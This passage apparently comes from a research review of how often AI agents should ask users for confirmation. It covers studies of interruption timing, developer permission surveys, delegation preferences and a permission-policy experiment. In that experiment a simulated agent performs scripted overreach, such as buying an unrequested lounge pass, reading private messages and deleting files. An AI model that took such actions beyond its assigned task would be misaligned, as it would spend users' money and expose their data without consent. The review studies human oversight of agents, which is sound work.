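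The 47% figure is not enough to show that about half of programmers tolerate frequent suggestions and the other half don't. Each participant judged one proactive version once, after 20 minutes of use, and many things besides temperament could have affected that judgment, such as which tasks they got and whether the first few suggestions were relevant. One participant wanted to choose when the assistant was on because "sometimes I found it useful and sometimes I didn't". If every programmer were like that, a group with identical tastes could still split evenly. To find a difference between people, researchers would have to ask the same people to judge the same version several times and check whether each person's judgments agreed more with their own earlier ones than with other people's.

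Chen and colleagues tested whether some kinds of people gained more than others. They found no significant difference by skill in Python (the programming language used) or by how often participants used AI tools, but only 9% of the sample, about six people, were beginners. Women's performance improved more than men's, by 24.6% (*p* = 0.04), but gender was one of three characteristics tested, and the sample had only about 22 women. The result also concerns how much work people completed, not how often they wanted to be interrupted, so it shouldn't be used to decide how often an agent checks in.

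In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 participants each try three versions of a programming assistant. The first responded only to the user's prompts and comments. The second started conversations and edited code by itself. The third did the same, but it also had a visible cursor that showed where it was working and let users attach conversations to particular lines of code. Compared with the first version, the second helped people understand the assistant's responses faster, but it also disrupted their work and left them less aware of what it was doing. The third version's cursor and attached conversations significantly reduced the disruption.

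The main result is again about design, but participants also disagreed about whether they would want such an assistant. Many liked being free to think about a program's overall structure while the assistant handled details, though some felt they no longer understood the code and worried about maintaining it. This could be a lasting difference in what people value. It could also depend on whether they imagined having to maintain the code, in which case the same person would welcome the assistant for a throwaway script and resent it when working on a product.

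### Help that arrives when the user stops

Users can also set the rule for when an AI interrupts. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 people solving Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a small grid to free a trapped one. A third of the participants had no help. Another third could press a button to make the AI take over for a chosen number of moves. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, choosing how long they would have to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Everyone started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents per AI move. Whatever remained counted towards their pay.

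The three groups made similar progress. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 on average and the button group at 4.1, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097). The difference became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often participants used the help (*p* = 0.028) or how far they got with the puzzles (*p* = 0.039), but not when they adjusted for the money left over (*p* = 0.083). The way help arrives can affect both how often people use it and how far they get, so these adjustments may bias the comparison as well as make it more precise. At most, the experiment suggests that people like help that arrives automatically under a rule they chose.

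Each participant used only one kind of help, so the comparison between button and timer can't show which one each person would prefer. But two button users asked for the AI to step in when they were struggling, and one timer user would rather have had a button, though none of them knew the other version existed.

Luo and colleagues asked the 22 participants who had received no help how they had solved the puzzles and when they would have wanted assistance. Of the 12 who planned their moves systematically, ten would have wanted help only on request. Of the nine who worked by trial and error, five would have wanted help to come automatically after failed attempts. Planners plausibly have more to lose from an uninvited move, since it could disrupt a plan they are holding in their heads. But the groups are small enough that the difference could be chance, and none of these participants had experienced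 either kind of help. How someone approaches a sliding puzzle may also have little to do with how they write software or answer email.

Luo and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure affinity for technology, which is closer to a trait and is roughly how readily someone engages with technical systems. Neither this nor prior experience with AI was associated with any of the participants' ratings of the AI. With only 44 people in the two groups that had help, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 would not have reached significance, so a modest relationship remains possible. The ratings also covered qualities such as the AI's competence and helpfulness, and someone could rate it highly on these and still want it to wait until asked.

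### The moment of the interruption

All these experiments were short, and the researchers chose the tasks. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, instead followed professional developers through five days of ordinary work in Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. Their assistant offered to improve the quality of the code when the developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, declined an AI edit, or committed a change (recorded finished work in the project's history). The developer could open the offer, dismiss it or ignore it.

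Of the 229 offers, 155 came after a commit, and developers opened 52% of those. They opened 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous instruction and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one developer compared these to advertising. A commit is a natural break, when people have less to keep in mind and may already be thinking about whether the code is any good.

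Some of the gap, however, may reflect what the assistant offered rather than when. After a commit, it offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit, it offered more help from an AI whose last attempt the developer had just turned down. Other evidence that timing matters comes from a two-month study cited by Bui and Evangelopoulos, in which delaying code suggestions, with the delay adjusted based on feedback, raised the share that developers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%.

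The field data do not show whether people differ, because Kuo and colleagues collected the usage records anonymously and could not match them to individual developers' survey answers. A few people who commit often could account for much of the 52%, or everyone might respond in about the same way. Active use also fell from 18 machines on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Kuo and colleagues report that the response to each kind of offer stayed stable over the five days, and they take this as a sign that people did not tire of the offers. But if the people who disliked the offers stopped using the assistant, the response rate should have risen, unless those who remained were growing tired of the offers and the two changes canceled out. People may also have dropped out for reasons unrelated to the interruptions.

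In their survey answers, some of the 15 developers who completed the study wanted more offers and others fewer, and some wanted detailed explanations while others wanted none. Two of the developers quoted can't be classed simply as liking or disliking initiative from an assistant. One preferred to call up the AI with keyboard shortcuts, yet wanted the offer of a review to appear automatically after any commit. Another wanted the assistant to go straight to the chat after a failed edit "without even asking me", yet found it annoying to dismiss offers that weren't needed.

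The second developer's wishes are consistent if they dislike being asked. In Horvitz's model, if a user values being asked little enough, the assistant should either act or do nothing. The first developer seems to want different things at different moments. Comments from two people are too few to establish how common either pattern is, but they are a reason not to place users on a single scale from "interrupt me less" to "interrupt me more".

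Bui and Evangelopoulos propose that coding agents should estimate the cost of interrupting a particular developer and stay silent when no message is worth that cost. They compared the public documentation of five deployed coding agents and found none that clearly described computing such a cost or treating silence as a deliberate choice, though the agents may do things their documentation leaves out. The signals they suggest for estimating the cost include whether the developer is idle, how fast they are editing, whether they are dealing with an incident, what is on their calendar and which messages they have recently dismissed. Most of these signals describe the developer's current situation, so an agent could use them to avoid interrupting at a bad time, but not to learn whether one developer minds interruptions more than another.

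### From suggestions to confirmation requests

Most of this evidence concerns unsolicited suggestions, which users can ignore more easily than confirmation requests. In the field study, developers ignored 31% of the offers that followed an ambiguous instruction, and their work went on as before. If Maria ignores or never sees her agent's request for approval to pay for a ride, the agent has to wait, give up, or do something else, and she may not have a ride.

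The other difference is what happens when the system doesn't interrupt. If a proactive assistant makes no suggestion, the user misses some help but their code stays as it was, whereas an agent that doesn't ask for confirmation may take an action the user would have refused. A user can therefore find a confirmation request as irritating as an unwanted suggestion and still be right to want it. So the 47% who preferred the persistent assistant can't be used to estimate how many people would accept frequent confirmation requests. The irritation might be similar, but the suggestions in the experiment didn't offer the protection that makes confirmation requests worth it.

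The findings on timing carry over better, since a request can disrupt a developer deep in a problem just as much as a suggestion can. Suppose that an agent could hold its requests until user B reached a natural break, and that this reduced the time B lost to each check-in from five minutes to one. B's asking threshold would fall from 50% to 10%, and the number of check-ins worth having would rise from two to ten, without any change in B. Some users who say they want fewer check-ins may therefore want better-timed ones. But holding requests back may stall the agent's work, and a decision about an airport ride at 6:40 can't wait until the afternoon's coding is done.

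Visible signs of what an agent is doing should also help with confirmation requests, perhaps more than with suggestions, because someone who has seen the agent move through the relevant files doesn't have to reconstruct the situation from the text of a command. Pu and colleagues tested this with suggestions and edits in a code editor, so its effect on approvals, especially on whether users catch bad actions, is still unknown.

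Inactivity is a much less reliable guide. In the puzzle experiment, every idle second cost the participant money, so Luo and colleagues could reasonably treat a pause as a sign that someone was thinking. But people often start an agent so they can do something else. If they stop typing, they may be stuck, reading, on the phone or out at lunch, and a confirmation request that arrives then could be well timed or block the work for an hour.

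Response times are also hard to interpret. In the field study, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to a suggestion in a chat that the assistant had started, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started the chat themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this to mean that well-timed suggestions are easier to take in. But the two kinds of chat also differed in content. In chats that developers started, 42% of the suggestions were example snippets, which they had to adapt to their own code, compared with 15% in chats that the assistant started, where most suggestions were ready-made changes. A suggestion that takes less time to read is usually an improvement, but a user who reads a confirmation request faster may only be checking it less. In the permission experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the display that helped people catch the most unsafe requests was also one that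 took them about twice as long as the conventional prompt.

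## How far apart are users in what they want agents to ask about?

Several studies have asked users directly how much they want agents to check with them. The two largest are surveys, one of developers who already use coding agents and one of adults considering everyday tasks such as booking travel or managing money. In both, some people want to decide nearly everything and others would hand over the whole job. But people agree more than this range suggests, especially about which actions need the most care.

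### What developers say about permission requests

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents want the agent to ask each time, while at the opposite end 20.6% approve by default. With a random sample of 107 people, the true shares could be from about 16% to 31% and from 14% to 29%, respectively. Both groups therefore probably exist, but either could be larger. At least 57% of respondents belong to neither.

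The wish to decide case by case may be more common than 22.4%. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who could set standing rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them. Someone willing to give an agent blanket permission for some things may still want to be asked about most others.

The survey's other figures don't sort users into separate types, because respondents could choose several answers. 47.7% say they read requests carefully and 33.6% say they skim, but these two figures and three related ones add up to about 159%. Someone who reads every deletion request carefully and skims the rest could truthfully choose both. One interviewee does something similar, skimming requests but reading more carefully when something is unfamiliar.

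The same is true of how people supervise agents. Since 69.2% step in as agents work and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring, at least ten people must do both, presumably on different jobs. Some interviewees give blanket approval for most actions but keep particular tools, credentials or sensitive code off-limits.

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, asked about check-ins more directly in a smaller survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. They ran the survey before designing an agent that learns when to ask. Eleven users wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper does not report what the other eight preferred.

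If those eight wanted to approve every edit, 38% of a group made up almost entirely of veteran programmers want very close supervision, but perhaps nobody does if the eight wanted to hear nothing until the work was finished. Shukla and colleagues conclude that their respondents did not want constant interruption, but the reported answers show this for only 13 of the 21. Even the eleven who chose milestones may want different things, because a milestone could be an approved plan, a finished function or a finished product.

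Twelve of the 21 also worried that using agents would erode their understanding of the code. For them, a check-in could be useful even when the agent has done nothing wrong, because it makes them look at the work. A developer with this worry might want as many check-ins as one who fears bad commands, but at different points and with different information.

### Where opinions converge and where they split

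Salerno and colleagues also asked people which permissions they were more likely to grant, which they were less likely to grant, and which they would never grant. The last column of the table, calculated from the published shares, gives the chance that two randomly chosen respondents answered differently. This chance is highest, at about 50%, when a group splits evenly.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Chance that two respondents differ |
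|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% | 4% |
| More likely when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% | 29% |
| More likely when the access has clear bounds | 81.3% | 30% |
| Less likely to let the agent delete files | 69.2% | 43% |
| Less likely when the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% | 44% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% | 47% |
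| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% | 48% |
| Would never grant root access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% | 49% |
| Would never let the agent delete | 23.4% | 36% |

Nearly everyone is more willing to let an agent read than to let it do other things. People disagree much more about deletion, and they are most evenly split over root access, personal information and sensitive data. For deletion, "less likely" and "never" were separate answers, and some respondents may have ticked both, so between 8 and 33 of the 107 ticked neither. They may still have reservations, since leaving a box empty takes less thought than ticking it.

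The 98.1% comes from a comparative question, so it shows that almost everyone places reading files among the safer actions. It doesn't show how many people would let an agent read files without asking, or how risky an action must be before each person wants the agent to ask. Users A and B, from the earlier example, could rank the 100 actions identically by risk even though A wants 30 check-ins and B wants two.

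Some of the disagreement, however, may come from the survey's broad categories. Two people who answer differently about deletion may be picturing different deletions, such as a temporary file and a customer database. They may also differ in how easily they can recover from a mistake. One interviewee relies on backups and on Git, the standard system for recording versions of code, to make mistakes recoverable. If the survey question had specified a particular file and whether it was backed up, some of the disagreement might have disappeared, and the rest would be better evidence of a difference between people.

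A user who would never grant a permission doesn't need to be asked about it. A standing rule that forbids the action protects them better and takes none of their attention. Only users who would sometimes say yes need a confirmation request, so the strictest users may want fewer requests about root access than more relaxed users do.

A third possibility is for the user to take over. When an agent asks to delete something, one interviewee asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. Another would probably install drivers or change system settings personally. For these two, a useful check-in would explain what needs doing and leave them to do it. A prompt with only "approve" and "deny" would not give them the option they want, because they may agree that a file should be deleted and still refuse to let the agent delete it.

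### Everyday tasks

Coding is an unusual case because developers can often inspect and reverse what an agent has done. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

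The answers covered the whole scale. People wanted the AI to do none of the task in 16.0% of cases, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and everything in 15.0%. In personal finance, the area closest to an agent that spends money, 18.7% wanted no automation and 17.0% wanted complete automation.

How much of a task people wanted to hand over to an agent varied much more within each area of life than between areas. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise the differences between areas, where averages ran from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). But the area accounts for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers, as calculated from the published averages and the overall distribution. An agent that knows only that a task involves travel therefore knows very little about how much of it a particular user wants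 to hand over.

Differences between people account for only part of the other 96%. Each area contained five tasks, and the same person might let an AI search for flights but not choose the holiday. People also answer the same five-point question somewhat differently on different occasions. Since everyone rated nine tasks, the data could show whether some people consistently wanted more automation than others, but the analysis focuses on average relationships and does not estimate how much of the remaining variance comes from such differences.

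Trust in the AI agent was the best predictor of wanting more automation. For each additional point of trust on a five-point scale, people wanted 0.47 points more automation, after adjustment for the other factors. Two people at opposite ends of the trust scale would therefore differ by about 1.9 points, almost half the automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take a leading role, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money. Those who worried about lost fulfilment wanted only slightly less automation. Concern about privacy made no significant difference after the same adjustment.

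People rated their trust in agents separately for each task. Average trust ranged from 2.49 for mental health to 3.33 for learning, so a user's trust in an agent that plans language lessons is only a weak guide to their trust in one that offers emotional support. The correlations between trust and desired automation also come from a single survey. People may want more automation because they trust the agent, or report more trust because they like the idea of handing over the task.

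General attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and frequency of use had no significant relationship with automation preference in the full model. These characteristics may still matter indirectly, since someone who likes AI in general may trust an agent more with each task and therefore want more automation. The model adjusts for trust, so its results would not show this effect. The finding suggests that if an agent already has a measure of how far a user trusts it with a task, a questionnaire about their attitude to AI would add little.

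### Keeping the final say

A person can want an agent to do nearly all of a task and still want to make the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues found no independent relationship between how much automation people wanted and how much collaboration they thought the task needed. So a user who chooses "a lot" of automation does not necessarily want few check-ins. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

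It is less clear how many people share this wish. Wheeler and colleagues write that participants often wanted the AI to do substantial work while people kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. Of the 2,156 written answers they analysed about how the AI should perform a task, 48.0% included a request for it to do the task or produce the finished result, 66.2% included a request for help, suggestions or joint work, and 25.6% included both. Only 8.8% explicitly stated that the person should keep the right to review, approve, choose or overrule.

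The 8.8% probably understates the wish to keep control. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted to approve anything, and someone who assumes that an agent will check before paying has little reason to mention it. Only people who wanted at least some automation were asked the question, and one researcher assigned the categories. When Wu and colleagues listed a check-in before critical or security-sensitive changes as an option, 65% of developers chose it. The two figures can't be compared directly because the people and tasks were different, but a list of options is bound to bring out wishes that people wouldn't write in an empty text box.

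Some participants wanted agents to show evidence of what they had done instead of asking first. One wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof. This user wanted control over the outcome, but a confirmation request before the cancellation wouldn't provide that proof. A product that let users adjust only the number of approvals would have no good setting for them.

All the tasks in the survey were hypothetical, so participants didn't experience the results of their choices. People might want fewer check-ins after the twentieth approval request in a week, or more after finding a wrong booking on their card statement. It's therefore hard to say whether the survey overstates or understates how many check-ins people would want in practice.

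### People who configure their own agents

For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions. These agents have memory and connected tools, and their users treat them as partners or friends. Six of the women had no programming experience before they started.

One participant lets her companion order takeaway food if it asks for confirmation at the end, and otherwise lets it act freely. She expects to discuss changes to its code or capabilities beforehand but can review routine activity afterwards. Another lets her companion write whatever it likes in its diaries and rarely interferes, but when it revealed her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise the disclosure. A third restricted her companion to read-only access after it modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection.

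A fourth participant connected an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her having to read the letters. Tom would presumably object strongly, and 58.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information. Her case differs somewhat because the companion sends the letters as its own, not under her name. Still, real people receive them, and a letter could reveal something about her. She saw the correspondence as part of the companion's own life and thought it should be private from her. She would forgo a check-in out of respect for the agent, a motive that is left out when we only weigh the burden of interruptions against possible losses.

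The same participant would probably not let her companion use a camera, even if the images never left her devices, because she wants to look her best in front of her partner. Nobody could infer this from her leniency about email, and a setting that classed her as either trusting or cautious would be wrong about either email or the camera.

These accounts show that such combinations exist, but not how common they are. All ten participants came from one social media platform, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. Feng and colleagues did not verify the configurations participants described. Still, even in this unusual group, the limits concern spending, damage to files and the spread of personal information, similar to those among developers.

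Feng and colleagues use this pattern to argue that users needn't review everything an agent writes for itself, but should be able to inspect and correct records about themselves and actions that affect others. She then wouldn't have to read the letters, but could still check what was written about her. This wouldn't settle when the agent should ask before sending a letter.

### Control and overload in the same person

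Before today's agents existed, people already disagreed about how much software should decide for them. For *Informing the Design of a Personalized Privacy Assistant* (2020), Colnago and colleagues interviewed 17 people about assistants that help users find out how nearby internet-connected devices collect data about them and, where possible, control that collection. They asked about three possible designs, each more autonomous than the last.

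In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), participants weighed a desire for control against a fear of cognitive overload. Some opposed even personalised recommendations because they feared losing control over privacy decisions. They went further than most of the developers, since a recommendation leaves the decision with the user. They must therefore have objected to something other than unauthorised action. Perhaps they expected the recommendations to steer them, or thought they would stop considering the alternatives.

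A user might want control over which cameras record them but not want to answer a question every time they enter a shop. Two people with both concerns could still choose different policies because they weigh them slightly differently, or because one passes far more cameras in a day. Interviews about a device that doesn't exist yet can reveal these concerns, but they can't establish how many requests it would take before one concern outweighs the other.

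### A wide spread, but not two kinds of user

There is good evidence that users differ widely, but much weaker evidence that there are two kinds of user, those who want to be asked and those who don't. If there were, moderate answers should be fairly rare, but in the survey of everyday tasks the most common answers were "a moderate amount" and "a lot". Two groups could still produce these answers, because a cautious person might choose "a moderate amount" for travel and a relaxed person might choose it for mental health. Averaging each person's nine answers would show more clearly whether people fall into separate groups.

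A small experiment at Amazon also found no single style that suited everyone. In *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, Akanksha Garg, Ishaani M and Rafael DeLaPena (2026) had 14 developers work with three versions of a coding agent. Seven preferred a confident version, three a cautious one and one the unmodified agent. One had no clear preference, and two rated all three poorly. The average ratings did not differ significantly. The split is weak evidence of lasting differences in taste, because the versions differed in much more than how often they asked, and 14 people choosing at random would also have disagreed.

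Recruitment and exclusions could have made the spread look larger or smaller than it is. Salerno and colleagues found respondents through professional contacts, social media and online communities for developers, and they warn that people with strong opinions about permissions may be over-represented, which would enlarge the groups at both extremes. The permission questions also excluded eight people who said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Some of them may use auto-approval, so the survey may have lost part of its most permissive group. The survey of everyday tasks required previous experience with AI, and 61.9% of its participants had a positive attitude toward AI, so it probably missed many people who would want an agent to do very little.

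How cautious people say they are also depends on the question. In the developer survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, so at least 24 people said the first but not the second. Some of them may watch the agent in other ways, but others may have found it easier to call themselves attentive than to claim a specific habit. Researchers who sorted these people into careful and careless users would get different groups depending on which question they used.

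Some differences that look personal may come from the respondent's job. Almost a third of the developers (30.8%) said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, so two people could answer differently even if they would behave the same way in the same setting. Someone who says they would "never" share sensitive data may also be describing a company rule. Salerno and colleagues kept the background questions short to reduce the burden on respondents, so they can't compare people by seniority, size of organisation or the tool they use.

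To separate differences between people from differences in their circumstances, researchers would need to give everyone the same concrete cases, each stating the action, whether anyone can undo it and who would bear the loss. None of these surveys repeated a question with the same person either, so some people who want an agent to ask each time may have been approving requests by default a month earlier.

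## Does a user have a stable preference that an agent could learn?

A survey that questions people once can show how much their preferences differ that day, but not whether those preferences last. This matters for an agent that adapts to its user, because it uses past preferences to predict future ones. How well it can do so depends on why people's answers differ. If most of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, an agent could learn a lot from a few answers. If most of it comes from differences between the actions, the agent would do better to study the actions. If most of it comes from passing moods, there is little to learn.

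### The parts of an answer

Suppose Maria and Tom each rate, from 0 to 10, how much they want their agent to ask before it books a ride, sends an email or deletes a file. They give their ratings now and again a month later:

| | Ride | Email | Deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, now | 10 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Maria, a month later | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tom, now | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Tom, a month later | 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

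A simple additive model treats each rating as a sum:

*y* = *m* + *u* + *a* + *v* + *t* + *e*

- *m* is the average of all the ratings, which is 6.
- *u* is the user's general leaning. Tom averages 7 and Maria 5, so *u* is +1 for him and −1 for her.
- *a* is the riskiness of the action in the eyes of users generally. It is −1 for the ride, 0 for the email and +1 for the deletion.
- *v* is this user's particular view of this action, meaning whatever their leaning and the action's riskiness don't explain.
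- *t* is change over time. Maria's ratings start one point above her own average and end one point below it, while Tom's average stays the same.
- *e* is noise, such as a hurried answer.

Tom's first rating for the ride is therefore 6 + 1 − 1 − 4 + 0 − 1 = 1. We would expect a 6 based on his leaning and the action's riskiness. His particular view lowers the rating by four points because he doesn't care which car he gets, and noise lowers it by one more.

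The variance of each part, which is the average of its squared values, measures how much it contributes to the differences between ratings:

| Part | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| General leaning (*u*) | 1.00 | 9% |
| Riskiness of the action (*a*) | 0.67 | 6% |
| Particular view of the action (*v*) | 8.00 | 74% |
| Change over time (*t*) | 0.50 | 5% |
| Noise (*e*) | 0.67 | 6% |

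The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from differences between groups, which here are people. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to separate task difficulty from an AI agent's inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same task, and the same calculation works for users. An agent knows which action it is about to take, so we can leave out *a*. General leaning then accounts for 1.00 of the remaining variance of 10.17, an intraclass correlation of 0.10. This is roughly how well one of a person's answers predicts their answer about a different action on another day. General leaning and particular view together account for 9.00, or 0.89 of the remaining variance, which is roughly how well an answer predicts the same person's answer about the same action.

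In this example, an agent that learned only how cautious Tom is in general would have little basis for deciding whether to ask before sending his next email, but learning his view of emails would help a lot. The numbers are invented, and a real study would need many people and a correction for the differences that chance produces in small samples. But the two correlations can differ this much, so whether users have a stable preference may depend on whether the question is about check-ins in general or about one kind of action.

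### Asking the same people again

A single answer from each person mixes all of these parts. Several answers about different actions, given on one day, let researchers estimate the person's general leaning and the riskiness of each action. But researchers still can't separate the person's view of a particular action from noise. A low rating for the ride could mean that Tom never minds about cars or that he was in a hurry. Tom has to rate the ride again for researchers to tell which, and he has to do so weeks later for them to detect change.

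Most of the available studies asked each person several questions but did not repeat any. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* has nine answers from each participant, one per area of life. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, collected 1,535 answers from 448 developers at Microsoft, about 3.4 each. They placed each answer on a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation. Most developers accepted AI that produces work under their oversight, but the accepted level varied substantially with the task and the person. The level was higher among developers with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk, which suggests that people have a general leaning.

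The study also gives a reason to expect large differences in developers' views on particular tasks. Developers were less willing to let AI act on their behalf in tasks they felt accountable for, and less willing to let it make decisions in tasks they identified with. They were more willing to hand over decisions in demanding tasks. Two developers with the same tolerance for risk can feel differently about code review because one regards it as their craft and the other as a chore. Some of the measured variation must be noise, though, since Choudhuri and colleagues inferred the levels from free-text answers and excluded 412 people whose answers had too little content to classify.

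*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) has more answers from each person, with 20 permission decisions per participant. Participants could agree or refuse to share their data, and either make that answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses that study's data from 203 participants, describes preferences as varying widely between users and, for each user, depending heavily on context. The same person would share their location with one app or for one purpose and withhold it for another.

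Research on other kinds of judgment can't supply the missing figure, because intraclass correlations vary too much. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) had people rate AI-written messages and found that most of the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.82, but the one for empathy was only 0.23. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 people each rated about 17 short case descriptions, and differences in how strict people were overall accounted for only about 8% of the variation left after adjusting for how the descriptions were produced.

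Studies that follow people over time are rarer still. *DoubleAgents* (2025) measured ten people's comfort with delegation three times over two consecutive days. The agent was adapting to them at the same time, so any change in comfort could just as easily reflect a better agent as a change in the person. *Tailored to you* (2026) covered a longer series of sessions, although it studied personalised chatbots, not check-ins. Its statistical models give each participant their own starting level and rate of change from session to session. For ratings of closeness, the starting levels had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points and the rates of change about 0.35 points per session. Differences in the rate of change would therefore take about six sessions to matter as much as differences in the starting level. If check-ins followed a similar pattern, an agent could learn something useful in the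 first week but would have to keep updating it.

### Yan's experiment with standing rules

One experiment on check-ins observed the same people at several points, although only minutes apart. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed data from 113 people in the United States who do not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated agent through one scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass the user had not requested.

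Participants first answered eight questions about whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act. There were two questions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Participants then used one of three permission designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category.

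| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with a reviewing model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

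The rules blocked little because most of them only required the agent to ask the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Under the "ask" rules, the agent asked participants about 199 cases of overreach, and they approved 133 (66.8%). Another 15 went ahead automatically under "allow", and "never" blocked 31.

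The earlier answers suggest that the 114 "ask" rules reflect a mixture of reasons, not just a strong preference for being asked. In 66 of the 140 cases, the participant had answered the two examples in a category differently, and 53 of these cases became "ask" rules. An "ask" rule makes sense for someone who wants the agent to pay a small necessary fee without asking but never to buy an optional extra, since no single rule about spending fits both wishes. Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on the recipient or the amount, might make it easier to decide in advance.

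In 52 cases, the participant had answered "ask" to both examples, and 51 of these became "ask" rules. In the other 22, the participant had answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but only 11 became the matching rule, while 10 became "ask". Wanting to be asked therefore looks far more stable than not wanting to be asked. Part of this apparent stability comes from the popularity of "ask", which most people would have chosen again even if their rules were unrelated to their earlier answers.

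The preference for "ask" was strong even in the private information category, where 23 of the 35 participants chose it and only ten chose "never". Both actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. But participants couldn't know in advance what the agent would request, and they may have thought it prudent to keep the option open.

Many participants also approved things they had earlier rejected. Under the "ask" rules, the agent requested permission for 56 cases of overreach that the participant had ruled out with "never" in the opening questions, and participants approved 24. Seventeen of the 35 participants did so at least once. Their preferences may have been unstable, but the wording had also changed. The opening question about private messages pointed out that "you didn't ask it to touch" them, while the later request said only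 that the agent wanted to read them. Someone could have a stable objection to overreach and not notice that this request was a case of it. The simulation also involved no real money or messages, so a careless approval did no harm.

Writing rules didn't bring outcomes closer to people's stated wishes either. Outcomes matched participants' earlier answers in 75.2% of comparable cases when participants approved every action, and in 74.1% with a reviewing model. The estimated match rate for participants who wrote rules was 3.3 points lower than with the reviewing model, with a confidence interval from 10.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher.

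### The same actions under different designs

The share of people who approved each case of overreach varied with both the action and the permission design:

| Overreach | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
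| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Based on these shares, differences between the actions account for about 17% of the variation in decisions among participants who decided on every action. Nearly all of this comes from the call to the airport, which most people apparently found harmless. For the other six actions, the figure is about 1%. The rest of the variation must come from people's general leanings, their views on particular actions, and noise, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The column would look nearly the same if the same third of participants approved all six actions or if everyone approved two of the six at random.

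The last column includes only the actions that an "ask" rule sent to the participant. People who wrote "never" for private information, for example, aren't counted in the bottom row for those actions, so the people who remain should be more willing to approve. But this selection effect can't explain the whole gap. If the rule-writers had approved overreach at the first group's rate of 40.3%, they would have approved about 99 of their 245 cases. Even if all 99 were among the 199 they were asked about, their approval rate would have been 50%, well short of 66.8%.

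The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan initially assigned participants at random, but after 100 submissions assigned all newcomers to the rule-writing design to enlarge its group. These newcomers made up 19 of the 35 rule-writers. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 participants from the randomised stage, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the first group (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the second (4.4 to 33.5). The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, although this comparison has only 16 rule-writers and its intervals are wide.

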